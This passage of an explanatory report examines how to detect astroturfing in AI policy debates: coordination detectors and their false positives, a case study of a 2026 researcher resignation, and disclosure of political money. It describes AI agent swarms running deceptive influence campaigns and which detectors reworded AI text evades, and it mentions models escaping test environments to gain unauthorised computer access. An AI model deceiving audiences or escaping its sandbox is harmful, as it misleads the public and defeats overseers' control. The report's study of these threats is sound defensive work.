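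Researchers also disagree about the right comparison group. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) tested similar measures against members of the US Congress, British parliamentarians and academics, and found that in realistic conditions the measures failed to separate genuine coordination from fake. Schoch and colleagues object that staff often run politicians' accounts, and that an astroturfing campaign imitates ordinary citizens. Their objection is fair for most of the campaigns they studied, but academics and politicians may be the better comparison in AI policy. Many people in that debate work on the subject professionally, at labs, think tanks and universities. They read the same papers, repost their colleagues and post during office hours, and these habits would make them look suspicious next to ordinary citizens.

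### Genuine activists coordinate too

Some of the most coordinated groups online are people with a shared grievance. In *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020) collected 11 million tweets from the month before the vote and compared the 10,782 users who reposted most. Earlier researchers had used a single cut-off to separate coordinated from uncoordinated accounts, but Nizzoli and colleagues raised the cut-off step by step to see which groups stayed connected.

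The Labour community shrank steadily as the cut-off rose, because many of its members had only weak ties to one another. A small group campaigning against the "loan charge", a British tax measure, stayed almost intact when only the strongest tenth of all ties remained. Activists for women who lost out when the state pension age changed also had a tightly organised core. Under a strict cut-off, the tax campaigners would therefore have looked like the most suspicious people in the election.

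Nizzoli and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how coordinated users were and how bot-like they seemed, or whether Twitter later suspended them. Pacheco and colleagues had similarly found that most coordinated accounts behaved like humans in two of the three case studies where they could check. Bot detection would miss these accounts, but looking for coordination instead would also pick up many people who aren't deceiving anyone.

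AI policy has several small, committed groups, including safety campaigners and open-source developers. If fifty of them agree in a group chat to post on the morning of a vote, their accounts will form a dense cluster in the data. They are astroturfing only if they hide who organised or paid for the effort.

### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

Even when a detector is fairly accurate, most of the accounts it flags can be real. Suppose 10,000 accounts post about an AI bill and 100 of them are fake. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 real ones will flag 90 fake accounts and 495 real ones. Only about 15 per cent of the 585 flagged accounts are fake.

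In the earlier worked example, the flag has a likelihood ratio of 90/5, or 18, which is strong evidence. But the odds start at 1 to 99, so they rise only to 18 to 99. If the investigator had started with a leaked list on which half the accounts were fake, about 95 per cent of the accounts the same detector flagged would have been fake.

Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, though not always enough. At the rates from the Russian campaign, a detector would catch 80 per cent of fake accounts and wrongly flag 1 per cent of real ones, so among 100 fake accounts and 9,900 real ones it would flag 80 fake and 99 real. Comparing accounts in pairs adds another difficulty, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. Ten thousand accounts make about 50 million pairs, so a coincidence that happens to one pair in a million will link about 50 pairs. This is one reason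 to require repeated matches.

Bot detectors have performed poorly when bots are rare. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) tested the third version of Botometer, then the most widely used bot detector in social science, on 4,134 accounts over three months. The accounts were chosen to be easy to classify, and included self-declared bots and national politicians. The data were weighted so that 15 per cent of accounts were bots. At a strict threshold from an earlier study, 41 per cent of the accounts that Botometer classed as bots were human, and it missed about 80 per cent of the bots. When the human accounts all belonged to German politicians, 76 per cent of the accounts classed as bots were human.

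Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged. Only one showed any automation, because she had set her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter too. Most of the others had been inactive. Scores also changed over time, and 7.4 per cent of the German politicians crossed the threshold at least once in the three months. A later version of Botometer performed better, but Rauchfleisch and Kaiser still advise researchers to check flagged accounts by hand.

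Published accuracy figures can also be too high because of the accounts researchers choose for comparison. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends testing detectors against genuine users who post as often as bots do, since randomly chosen users are too easy to tell apart from bots. A detector that has not been tested this way is likely to mistake someone who argues about AI all day for a bot.

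### Campaigns written by AI

Much of the evidence so far depends on hired agents copying and pasting, but a language model can reword a message a thousand times at almost no cost. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a *malicious AI swarm* as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to responses, work across platforms and need little human oversight. Such agents could also vary their posting times and spend months becoming familiar members of a community.

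This is partly a forecast. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), the components already exist, but nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. A more modest possibility is a human operator directing a set of AI-written personas, which requires only AI to reword text. But autonomy makes it harder to say who arranged a campaign. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control.

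*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested how well detectors find coordinated campaigns. The researchers planted campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 fake channels among real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels, most of which covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each fake channel as cover, plus one or four posts pushing a fictional story. Because the researchers planted the campaigns themselves, they knew exactly which channels belonged to each one.

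Each score in the table is the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| What the detector matches | Where it does well | Where it does badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical text within an hour | Copied posts: perfect | Reworded posts: 0.36–0.53 |
| The same link within an hour | Posts with a shared link: perfect | Posts without one: no information |
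| Posts in the same two minutes | Posting within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Posting spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording within six hours | Reworded stories with distinctive names: 0.86–0.93 | Campaigns of only five channels: 0.63 |
| Similar meaning within six hours | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One vague post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

Matching by meaning worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. It failed in practice on the quiet campaigns, despite respectable scores. An analyst who reviewed the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign, because some genuine channels resembled each other even more closely.

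Lowering the threshold to catch the quietest campaign made the detector wrongly flag about 17 per cent of genuine channels. It flagged 30 per cent of alternative geopolitics channels, 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Some of these groups are small, so the percentages are rough. Antonakaki and Ioannidis think channels that relay the same sources are the most likely to be wrongly flagged. In AI policy, the equivalent might be accounts that all summarise the same lab announcements or the same newsletter.

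The detectors did even worse when AI agents also played the genuine channels. Every method failed in that simulation because the "genuine" posts were about 40 times more alike, by the detector's own score, than real ones. Some of these agents repeated the campaign's story after seeing it, and the detector then flagged several of them as campaign members. As more real people use AI to write posts, their writing may become similar enough to hide a campaign, though nobody has yet measured how much this has happened.

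Some account and timing data can reveal a coordinated campaign even when its posts are reworded. In 2023 researchers found a network of 1,140 Twitter bots that used ChatGPT to write its posts. In tests by Ariyarathne and colleagues, detectors based on shared reposts and on synchronised activity both scored 0.99 on this network. The first method worked because the bots spread similar content, and the second because they posted on noticeably different schedules from the human accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest looking at an account's history, its place in the network over time, and who influences whom. Platforms can also see data that outsiders can't, such as the internet addresses from which accounts log in.

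A patient operator can fake or buy much of this, including old accounts with plausible histories. Schroeder and colleagues therefore aim to make campaigns more expensive and more likely to be discovered, and don't expect to prevent them all. They also warn that people may discredit real opponents by falsely accusing them of being bots, which is tempting when each side already believes the other is fake.

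### Applying the method to AI policy

None of the detection studies described here examined accounts that argue about AI policy. They covered campaigns about elections, wars, protests and cryptocurrencies, so their error rates may not apply to AI policy debates. A convincing study of AI policy accounts would collect posts from both sides of a dispute, compare suspected accounts with those of equally active people who work on AI, and set its thresholds before looking at the results.

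If a study of account and timing data found that accounts with no declared connection repeatedly published the same original sentences within a minute of each other, that would be strong evidence of common instructions or a common owner. Similar opinions posted on the day of a major announcement would be almost no evidence of coordination. Neither finding would show who paid, because identifying a funder usually takes a subpoena, a spending record or a leak.

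Finding no signs of coordination would not rule out astroturfing. Suppose a company pays twelve popular video makers to voice a fear of AI, or a fear of AI regulation, and lets each of them choose the words and the week. Their accounts are old, their followers are real, and no two posts match. Almost every detector described here would classify the video makers as independent, because only the contract connects them.

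## Case report: the Coxon resignation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities). The thread had more than 100 million views by the next day, and people soon called it a set-up.

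### The thread and its reception

Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. He said the labs' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of competition, and Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

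Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that "[t]his is not a marketing stunt." He said that, if anything, executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

Several people still at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising advanced models, wrote that senior employees tend to be the most worried. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly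 accurate".

Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found these replies more shocking than the resignation. Within five days Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had joined in. *I Agree With Jacob*, a personal blog post (paddo, 2026), quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

| US Eastern time | Event |
| --- | --- |
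| 8 September, just before 8 p.m. | The Wall Street Journal publishes an exclusive story on the resignation |
| 8:04 p.m. | Coxon starts his thread |
| By about 8:20 p.m. | Three people from AI-policy groups have quoted it |
| 9:27 p.m. | Hubinger agrees |
| 11:36 p.m. | Benton agrees |
| 9 September, 2:18 a.m. | Marks agrees |
| 9 September | Axios, TIME and Fox News carry interviews with Coxon |
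| 24 September | Pirate Wires, a technology news outlet, reports that a public relations firm booked his interviews |

The exact times of the four researchers' posts come from the post IDs, in which X encodes the moment of posting. The newspaper's time and the three quick quotes come from The Daily Wire, a conservative news site whose opinion piece called the affair "an op". That piece collects most of the early suspicions, which the sections below examine in turn.

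### The newspaper exclusive

Coxon must have talked to the Journal before he posted anything, because its reporter needed time to interview him, confirm his employment and write the story. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* says he gave the newspaper an exclusive. The Daily Wire reports that he posted his thread within 20 minutes after the article appeared.

That is how an ordinary exclusive works. The source offers the story to one outlet and stays quiet until it publishes, and the outlet usually agrees to a publication time in return for being first. An embargo is the same arrangement with several outlets. Once the story is out, the source is free to speak and has good reason to do so while readers are looking for him. A minister who resigns over a war might do the same.

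The timing shows that Coxon planned his publicity with a newspaper, but not that anyone else helped him. A publicist would have arranged an exclusive, but a researcher might also have arranged one by emailing a reporter. The exclusive is slight evidence of professional help, because a publicist would perhaps have been more likely to think of it.

The Daily Wire also complains that the Journal waited until its tenth paragraph to mention how recently Coxon had joined Anthropic. The complaint is reasonable, but it is about the Journal's editing.

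### Three quotes in fifteen minutes

Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates non-profits, raised the suspicion about the quick quotes. He reported that the first three people to quote the thread, all within 15 minutes, were Encode AI's top lawyer, the AI Policy Network's policy chief and the leader of the AI Futures Project. All three organisations favour restrictions on AI.

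They also share a donor, Jaan Tallinn, a creator of Skype and an investor in Anthropic. By Thayer's count, the grants Tallinn has made on the advice of the Survival and Flourishing Fund include more than $2.5 million to the AI Futures Project since 2024, $516,000 to Encode AI in 2025, and $2 million to the AI Policy Institute, an affiliate of the AI Policy Network. Thayer asked what the odds were of all this happening by chance.

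The chance that several people would quote the thread within 15 minutes without a plan depends on how many interested people could see it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 people who follow AI policy closely would see the thread if they were online. If 5 per cent of them are online in those 15 minutes, 25 people see it. If each has a 10 per cent chance of quoting it, we would expect 2.5 quick quotes on average without any plan, and three or more would appear about 46 per cent of the time. If a planned campaign would produce three or more 90 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is only about 2.

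The result is very different if the audience was smaller. Coxon had hardly used his account, so he may have had few followers. With 50 interested people instead of 500, we should expect an average of 0.25 quotes, and three or more would appear in about one in 500 cases. The ratio would then exceed 400, and Thayer would have strong evidence of a plan.

The larger number is probably closer to the truth, because the Journal had named Coxon before he posted, so people could find him without following him. AI insiders also spend a lot of time on X, which Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) compares to a live chat among Silicon Valley's AI obsessives. A reporter might also have asked policy groups for comment before the story came out, or Coxon might have told a friend. Either would have given some people advance notice without a campaign.

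The shared donor is weaker evidence than it seems. If half the people likely to quote such a thread work for groups that Tallinn supports, three people who quote it will all work for such groups by chance one time in eight. If only one in twenty does, that will happen one time in 8,000. Thayer doesn't give the proportion, but people who rush to share a call for slower AI development tend to work at organisations that campaign for it, and Tallinn is a major donor to such organisations.

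Critics have also linked Coxon personally to money from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and funds much AI safety research. That claim holds only if Coxon received a payment, but the grants Thayer lists went to the organisations whose staff quoted Coxon.

### The dormant account, the short job and the fellowship

The Daily Wire describes Coxon's account as dormant, with virtually no earlier activity, and infers that powerful people wanted his post to spread. A burst of activity after a long silence may mean an account has a new purpose, but Coxon's purpose was clear. He posted under his own name about his resignation, and his employer's staff recognised him. As a researcher at a secretive company, he may also have had little he could safely post before he left.

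Reports of how long he worked at Anthropic differ:

- **Six weeks:** ZeroHedge, a finance and news site, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Questions Arise About Anthropic Researcher Who Predicts AI Doom*. Elon Musk responded that it "seems like a setup".
- **About two months:** the technology site TechSpot, whose writer midian182, in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction*, dates the move from OpenAI to July.
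- **Four months:** Coxon himself, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
- **Five months at most:** The Daily Wire.

Coxon's own figure deserves the most weight, since he was there and Anthropic could easily expose a false one. He was a newcomer on any of these figures, but a short stay is about as likely whether or not he planned to quit when he joined. The Daily Wire concludes that he "clearly arrived at Anthropic with the idea of quitting in mind". The Journal reported that he had moved there because of its reputation for safety, and a person who joins for that reason may leave quickly if the company disappoints him.

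Coxon's short stay limits what he can testify to. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he was worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), on Megyn Kelly's website, uses the word "whistleblower" loosely, because he exposed no particular wrongdoing. His admission also counts in his favour, because someone inventing a scandal for effect would probably have claimed to have seen one.

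Coxon has a mathematics degree from Cambridge and, according to Gizmodo, worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which counts against the Daily Wire's claim that he has no impressive technical background.

The last of the early suspicions concerns Newspeak, a British organisation that The Guardian once described as trying to "hack" politics. The writer Brian Chau found Coxon's photograph on its website, and Crowdfund Insider reports that Coxon was in its 2021 fellowship cohort. The Daily Wire calls him a political operative. A fellowship five years earlier suggests that he was interested in politics and perhaps had some friends who know how campaigns work, but it is very little evidence of who, if anyone, directed him in 2026.

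### The public relations firm

A more serious allegation appeared two weeks later, on 24 September, when Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI-safety clients, had been booking Coxon's interviews. The report relied on two unnamed people and an email. Forum user SmokingJoe (2026) reproduced the outlet's summary in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. According to that summary, a source with direct knowledge also said that DEY. had booked Nate Soares, another AI-safety figure, in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

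This matters because Coxon said no when Bret Baier asked him on Fox News whether he had coordinated his resignation with any third party. Neither Coxon nor DEY. seems to have replied publicly to the Pirate Wires report.

The allegation could mean several things. DEY. may have started helping Coxon after the thread went viral, when he had no press office and every television network was asking for him. In that case, his answer to Baier could have been true, since the question was about the resignation. If DEY. was already helping him before 8 September, the answer was false, unless he took the question more narrowly. If an advocacy group was paying DEY. for the work, the public also had an interest in knowing which group.

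Pirate Wires' main claim, that the firm booked interviews, fits all three possibilities. Only the claim about Soares points to planning before the resignation, and it rests on one anonymous person. Even if it is accurate, a publicist might well have booked Soares that week without having heard of Coxon. He had co-written a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, and AI agents had been in the news all summer for breaking into computer systems. The email could be better evidence than either person's memory, depending on who sent it and when. The summary doesn't identify who paid.

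Coxon did not answer messages from the Associated Press, which supplies news to outlets around the world and whose report appeared in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). This fits poorly with a tightly managed campaign, because a professional publicist is unlikely to have planned it, although Coxon may have missed the messages in a busy week.

### What Coxon gave up

Coxon told Axios that Anthropic employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and that he left two months too early. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their stock.

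This is close to the kind of costly act that distinguishes sincere people from pretenders. Someone who wanted both the money and the attention could have waited until November, collected the shares and posted the same thread. Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares on the stock market, which was a further reason to wait. However, Axios gives no figure for the loss, and the account of it comes from Coxon.

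He kept his shares in OpenAI. If talk of extinction raises the value of every leading lab, he could still profit from it, and his remark about Anthropic's valuation does not address this. But the thread accused OpenAI of recklessness and suggested a ban on improving models, and someone trying to raise an AI company's share price would be unlikely to do either.

Coxon also gained fame and probably better job prospects. He said that he might write independent commentary or work for an organisation that audits AI companies, and Gizmodo observed that he would have more choices than he had the week before. But his motives should be judged by the reward he could have expected when he resigned, and earlier departures suggested that publicity was unlikely to make up for the shares he gave up. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint and drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why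 did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril, drew about 1 million in two days. Both were much better known in the field than Coxon, who was a junior researcher.

### Why this resignation spread

Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times Leike's total, according to paddo. Each display of the post counts as a view, so one person can account for several. The Daily Wire takes the number as a sign of manipulation, but Obsolete, a journalist's newsletter, argues that no astroturfing campaign can produce 100 million views in a day. If one could, it says, the AI industry would have a much better image.

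Obsolete's argument weakens the claim that a campaign manufactured the whole audience. But a campaign could still have given the thread its first push, and a small, well-timed push can have a large effect. The view count is therefore poor evidence of whether anyone planned the launch.

Circumstances had also changed since Leike resigned. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computers. In OpenAI's case, the computers belonged to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist had urged a slowdown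 two days before Coxon's thread. Coxon told Wired that the response was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to the escapes.

Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already working on a bill to pause AI development, endorsed the thread at once. According to a count cited by The Daily Wire, two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives responded with calls for regulation, and all but three were Democrats. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the three Republicans, called the risk "scary as hell".

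The replies from Anthropic's staff may have been part of a *preference cascade*, in which people who privately hold an opinion begin to express it because others have done so. The economist Timur Kuran used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. In a group of five employees who share a fear, the first might speak whatever the others do, the second once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on. All five would then end up speaking. If the second employee waited for two colleagues instead of one, only the first would speak, even though the beliefs of all five would be the same.

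A cascade can therefore produce a sudden burst of agreement with no organiser. It also explains how two similar resignations can have very different effects. Coxon's claim that senior people hide their fear from the press describes the conditions for a cascade, and Marks wrote that many staff at AI developers desperately wanted to slow down. The idea fits less well because hundreds of employees had already signed the July letter, so agreeing took much less courage by September.

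The replies look unscripted. They came about 1.4, 3.5 and 6.2 hours after the thread began. Hubinger defended Anthropic's intentions and added that the risk from present models was low, while Marks wrote about commercial incentives and the race between developers. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that Marks spoke in a personal capacity. One would expect replies like these from colleagues who read the thread that evening and had opinions about it, though an organiser could also have asked for varied replies.

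### Four explanations compared

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company stunt | Anthropic approves the message, benefits from it and looks after the messenger | Staff agreed publicly, and so did the chief executive | Coxon attacked Anthropic, asked its staff to reconsider their jobs and lost his shares |
| Advocacy campaign | Campaigners know in advance and have allies and interviews ready | Three quick quotes; anonymous claims about DEY. | No known payment to Coxon; the quotes have an innocent explanation |
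| Ordinary press exclusive | One newspaper publishes first, the thread follows within minutes, and other outlets follow the next day | Events happened in that order | It leaves the colleagues' support unexplained |
| Employees speaking once others had | Others have spoken earlier; replies arrive over several hours in different words | The July letter; the timing and content of the replies | It leaves the exclusive and the outside groups' quick quotes unexplained |

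The theory that the resignation was a company stunt is the weakest of the four. The Daily Wire suggests a motive: OpenAI had just released a model that it said beat Anthropic's, and frightened legislators might hold back Anthropic's competitors. But having an employee say that Anthropic is behaving irresponsibly would be an odd way to promote it as the responsible choice. The trade publication ContentGrip treated the affair as a public relations failure, under the headline *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*. One could reply that Coxon criticized Anthropic to make the stunt convincing, but then nothing Coxon wrote could have counted against the theory.

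In a milder and more plausible version, Anthropic had no part in the resignation but made use of it afterwards. Amodei's agreement with Coxon, and the essay on pacing AI development that he published that week, would fit this version, but they would also fit if he sincerely shared Coxon's view.

The remaining three explanations could all be true. Coxon could have offered the Journal an exclusive, colleagues could have spoken up because the moment seemed right, and a publicist could have handled the interviews. AI-safety groups do try to spread their message. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* reports that in July the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, helped pay for a residency whose fellows had to post a short video every day. Such groups would plausibly have helped Coxon if he had asked. Still, the exclusive and the cascade of colleagues speaking up account for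 nearly everything on the public record. The advocacy campaign is needed mainly to explain what Pirate Wires' unnamed sources say.

### Sincerity, coordination, disclosure and truth

**Sincerity.** Coxon very probably believes his warning. The best evidence is that he forfeited shares, and his refusal to accuse Anthropic of misconduct he had not seen also points that way. A contract with DEY. would hardly weaken this conclusion, since sincere people hire publicists too.

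**Coordination.** Coxon coordinated with The Wall Street Journal. He may also have coordinated with advocacy groups or a public relations firm before 8 September, but this is unproven. How quickly the quotes appeared makes it somewhat more likely, and the claim about Soares would make it much more likely if a named person or a dated document confirmed it. Almost no evidence suggests that anyone organised the replies from Anthropic's staff.

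**Disclosure.** Readers knew who Coxon was and where he had worked, so the thread was not astroturfing in the usual sense. It is unclear whether he misled Fox News viewers about having help. The date DEY. began working for him would largely settle that, and the name of whoever paid the firm would show whether he had a hidden sponsor. If he did, viewers were entitled to know, even if the sponsor agreed with everything he already wanted to say.

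**Truth.** The thread claims that AI could kill everyone and that many who build it fear this. Hubinger, Marks and Benton gave real support to the claim about that fear when they agreed under their own names, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is a personal estimate, and colleagues who work together, read the same papers and talk every day are not independent witnesses. Willison (2026) notes on his personal blog that the software engineer Bryan Cantrill called his reply to Coxon "The contagion of fear", and fear can spread through an office whether or not it is justified. The Daily Wire objects that Coxon never explained how an AI agent gets from hacking a website to destroying humanity, when much critical infrastructure has no connection to the internet. Answering that objection would require arguments and experiments,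 and Coxon's lost shares have no bearing on it.

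## Filings, contracts and leaks: who pays for AI policy messages

Identifying who pays a video maker with real followers requires a record of the payment, since posting times can't show it. US law makes some payment records public and lets organisations keep the rest private. Some of what outsiders know about hidden money in AI policy therefore comes from accidents, such as when an agency offered work to a journalist who covers paid influencers.

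### What each kind of record contains

Super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, disclose the most because they must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Leading the Future, the largest super PAC working for light AI regulation, launched in August 2025 and raised $50.3 million by the end of the year, according to NOTUS's report on its filing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. So did Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI. When a donor is another organisation, though, the filing lists that organisation but usually not its own donors.

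A 501(c)(4) is a non-profit that may campaign on issues and generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly. Election work can't be its primary activity, which usually means that less than half its spending can go to elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Its annual tax return covers its income, grants and best-paid contractors, but the public copy omits donors' names, and a return for 2026 may not appear until November 2027. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) uses the common term "dark money" for groups that spend on elections without disclosing their funders.

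Google and Meta publish libraries of the political ads they sell, with the advertiser's name and rough figures for cost and views. These libraries don't include payments that sponsors make directly to creators, because the sponsors buy nothing from the platform.

Organisations that lobby the federal government report every three months which issues they worked on and roughly what they spent. They don't have to say which side they took or break down their spending by issue. *The Influence Machine* puts federal lobbying by technology companies with major AI operations at more than $100 million in 2025, but some of that will have gone on tax, competition law and other matters. The reports also leave out advertising that urges the public to write to Congress.

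Some foundations publish databases of their grants, and critics of AI-safety groups rely on them heavily. The databases show that an organisation received money, but rarely what it then paid a particular writer or video maker.

A creator who is paid to talk about AI policy may have no clear federal duty to name the sponsor. The Federal Trade Commission tells people who endorse a product to disclose any payment their audience wouldn't expect, but its guidance is about commerce and probably doesn't cover a video on whether America should beat China at AI. The Federal Election Commission requires a "paid for by" notice on many online ads about candidates, but this doesn't apply to a video that mentions no candidate.

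### How the donor's name drops out

Suppose an investor gives $1 million to a super PAC, which passes $500,000 to an affiliated non-profit. FEC filings show both payments. But the non-profit has also collected $10 million from donors it doesn't have to name, so when it pays a marketing agency $2 million, outsiders can't tell whose money the agency received. The agency hires 300 creators at $5,000 each and keeps the remaining $500,000. A viewer trying to find out who paid for a video would have to get the agency's name from the creator, the non-profit's name from the agency and the donors' names from the non-profit, and any of them could refuse.

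If an investor gives to a non-profit, and the non-profit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing lists only the non-profit as the donor. Public First Action, a non-profit and the main opponent of Leading the Future, sends money to super PACs. Leading the Future has sent money in the opposite direction, from its super PAC to a non-profit called Build American AI.

The recipients of a super PAC's spending can be just as hard to find. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. If a filing lists such a company as the payee, readers can't see who the company then paid. A watchdog alleges that the practice breaks FEC disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

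### A proven case: the net neutrality comments

The best-documented case of fake public support in US technology policy comes from the 2017 debate over net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited public comment on whether to repeal the rule and received more than 22 million comments. In May 2021 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

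There was fraud on both sides of the net neutrality debate. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal. Bradbury reports in *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake* that a college student used software to file 9.3 million comments in favour of net neutrality under made-up names.

The broadband industry spent $4.2 million on its campaign against net neutrality, or about 50 cents per fake comment. It ran the campaign through Broadband for America, a non-profit whose members include AT&T, CenturyLink, Charter and Comcast, according to Common Dreams (2021). Investigators quoted in Fierce Network's *NY AG accuses broadband companies of fueling fake net neutrality comments* said the aim was to "manufacture 'widespread grassroots support'" and give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal.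 To sign up real supporters, the group's lobbying firm hired lead generators, companies that collect people's details by offering prizes such as gift cards, but nearly all of them invented the responses. The scheme also produced 500,000 fabricated letters to Congress, according to Free Press' *New York Attorney General Finds the Broadband Industry Funded Illegal Scheme* (2021).

Three of the lead generators, responsible for 5.3 million of the comments, agreed to pay more than $4.4 million, and two of them had used the same methods on other agencies and lawmakers, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments on FCC’s Net Neutrality* (2021). The companies that funded the campaign faced no penalties. Investigators found no evidence that they had "direct knowledge of fraud", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) reported, and so did not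 find that they had broken New York law. But in the Attorney General's report, as quoted by Law&Crime, investigators wrote that the companies' conduct "raises serious concerns".

Journalists had uncovered part of the story by 2019, when BuzzFeed News published its own investigation. Its later article *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* compares that investigation with the official findings. Unlike the journalists, the Attorney General's office could compel people to hand over documents, and in October 2018 it subpoenaed more than a dozen trade groups, lobbying contractors and advocacy organisations. No one has yet published findings from an investigation of paid AI policy messages that had such powers, so the evidence in the AI cases is weaker.

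The industry's campaign was astroturfing by any definition, since it hid its sponsor and faked its supporters. The student also faked public opinion, but no one has shown that he had a hidden sponsor. The broadband companies' defence recurs in the AI cases, where a sponsor pays a contractor to produce support, the contractor deceives people, and the sponsor says it didn't know.

### Leading the Future: named donors, hidden subject

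AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups by September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center, whose count includes money on both sides of the regulation debate. Anyone can look up the main donors to the super PAC Leading the Future. They are harder to identify from its advertisements, partly because it works through two other super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It gave each of them $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A voter who looks up Think Big's donors will find Leading the Future and must then look up that group's donors.

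*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. Think Big told voters in Utah that they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", while an ad in Texas praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) traced the Gober campaign to American Mission. The network behind both campaigns was interested in how the two men would vote on AI, and evidently not in promoting a view on MAGA. Most ads by AI super PACs, including those that favour regulation, don't mention AI.

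The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, who had written a state AI safety bill, ran and lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from FEC records that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him. Think Big attacked Bores over his past job at Palantir, a software company co-founded by one of the network's backers, and accused him of helping immigration officers deport people.

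These ads mislead voters about what their sponsors want. But the super PACs ran them under their own names and reported their main donors, so they are funded advocacy with a concealed motive rather than astroturfing.

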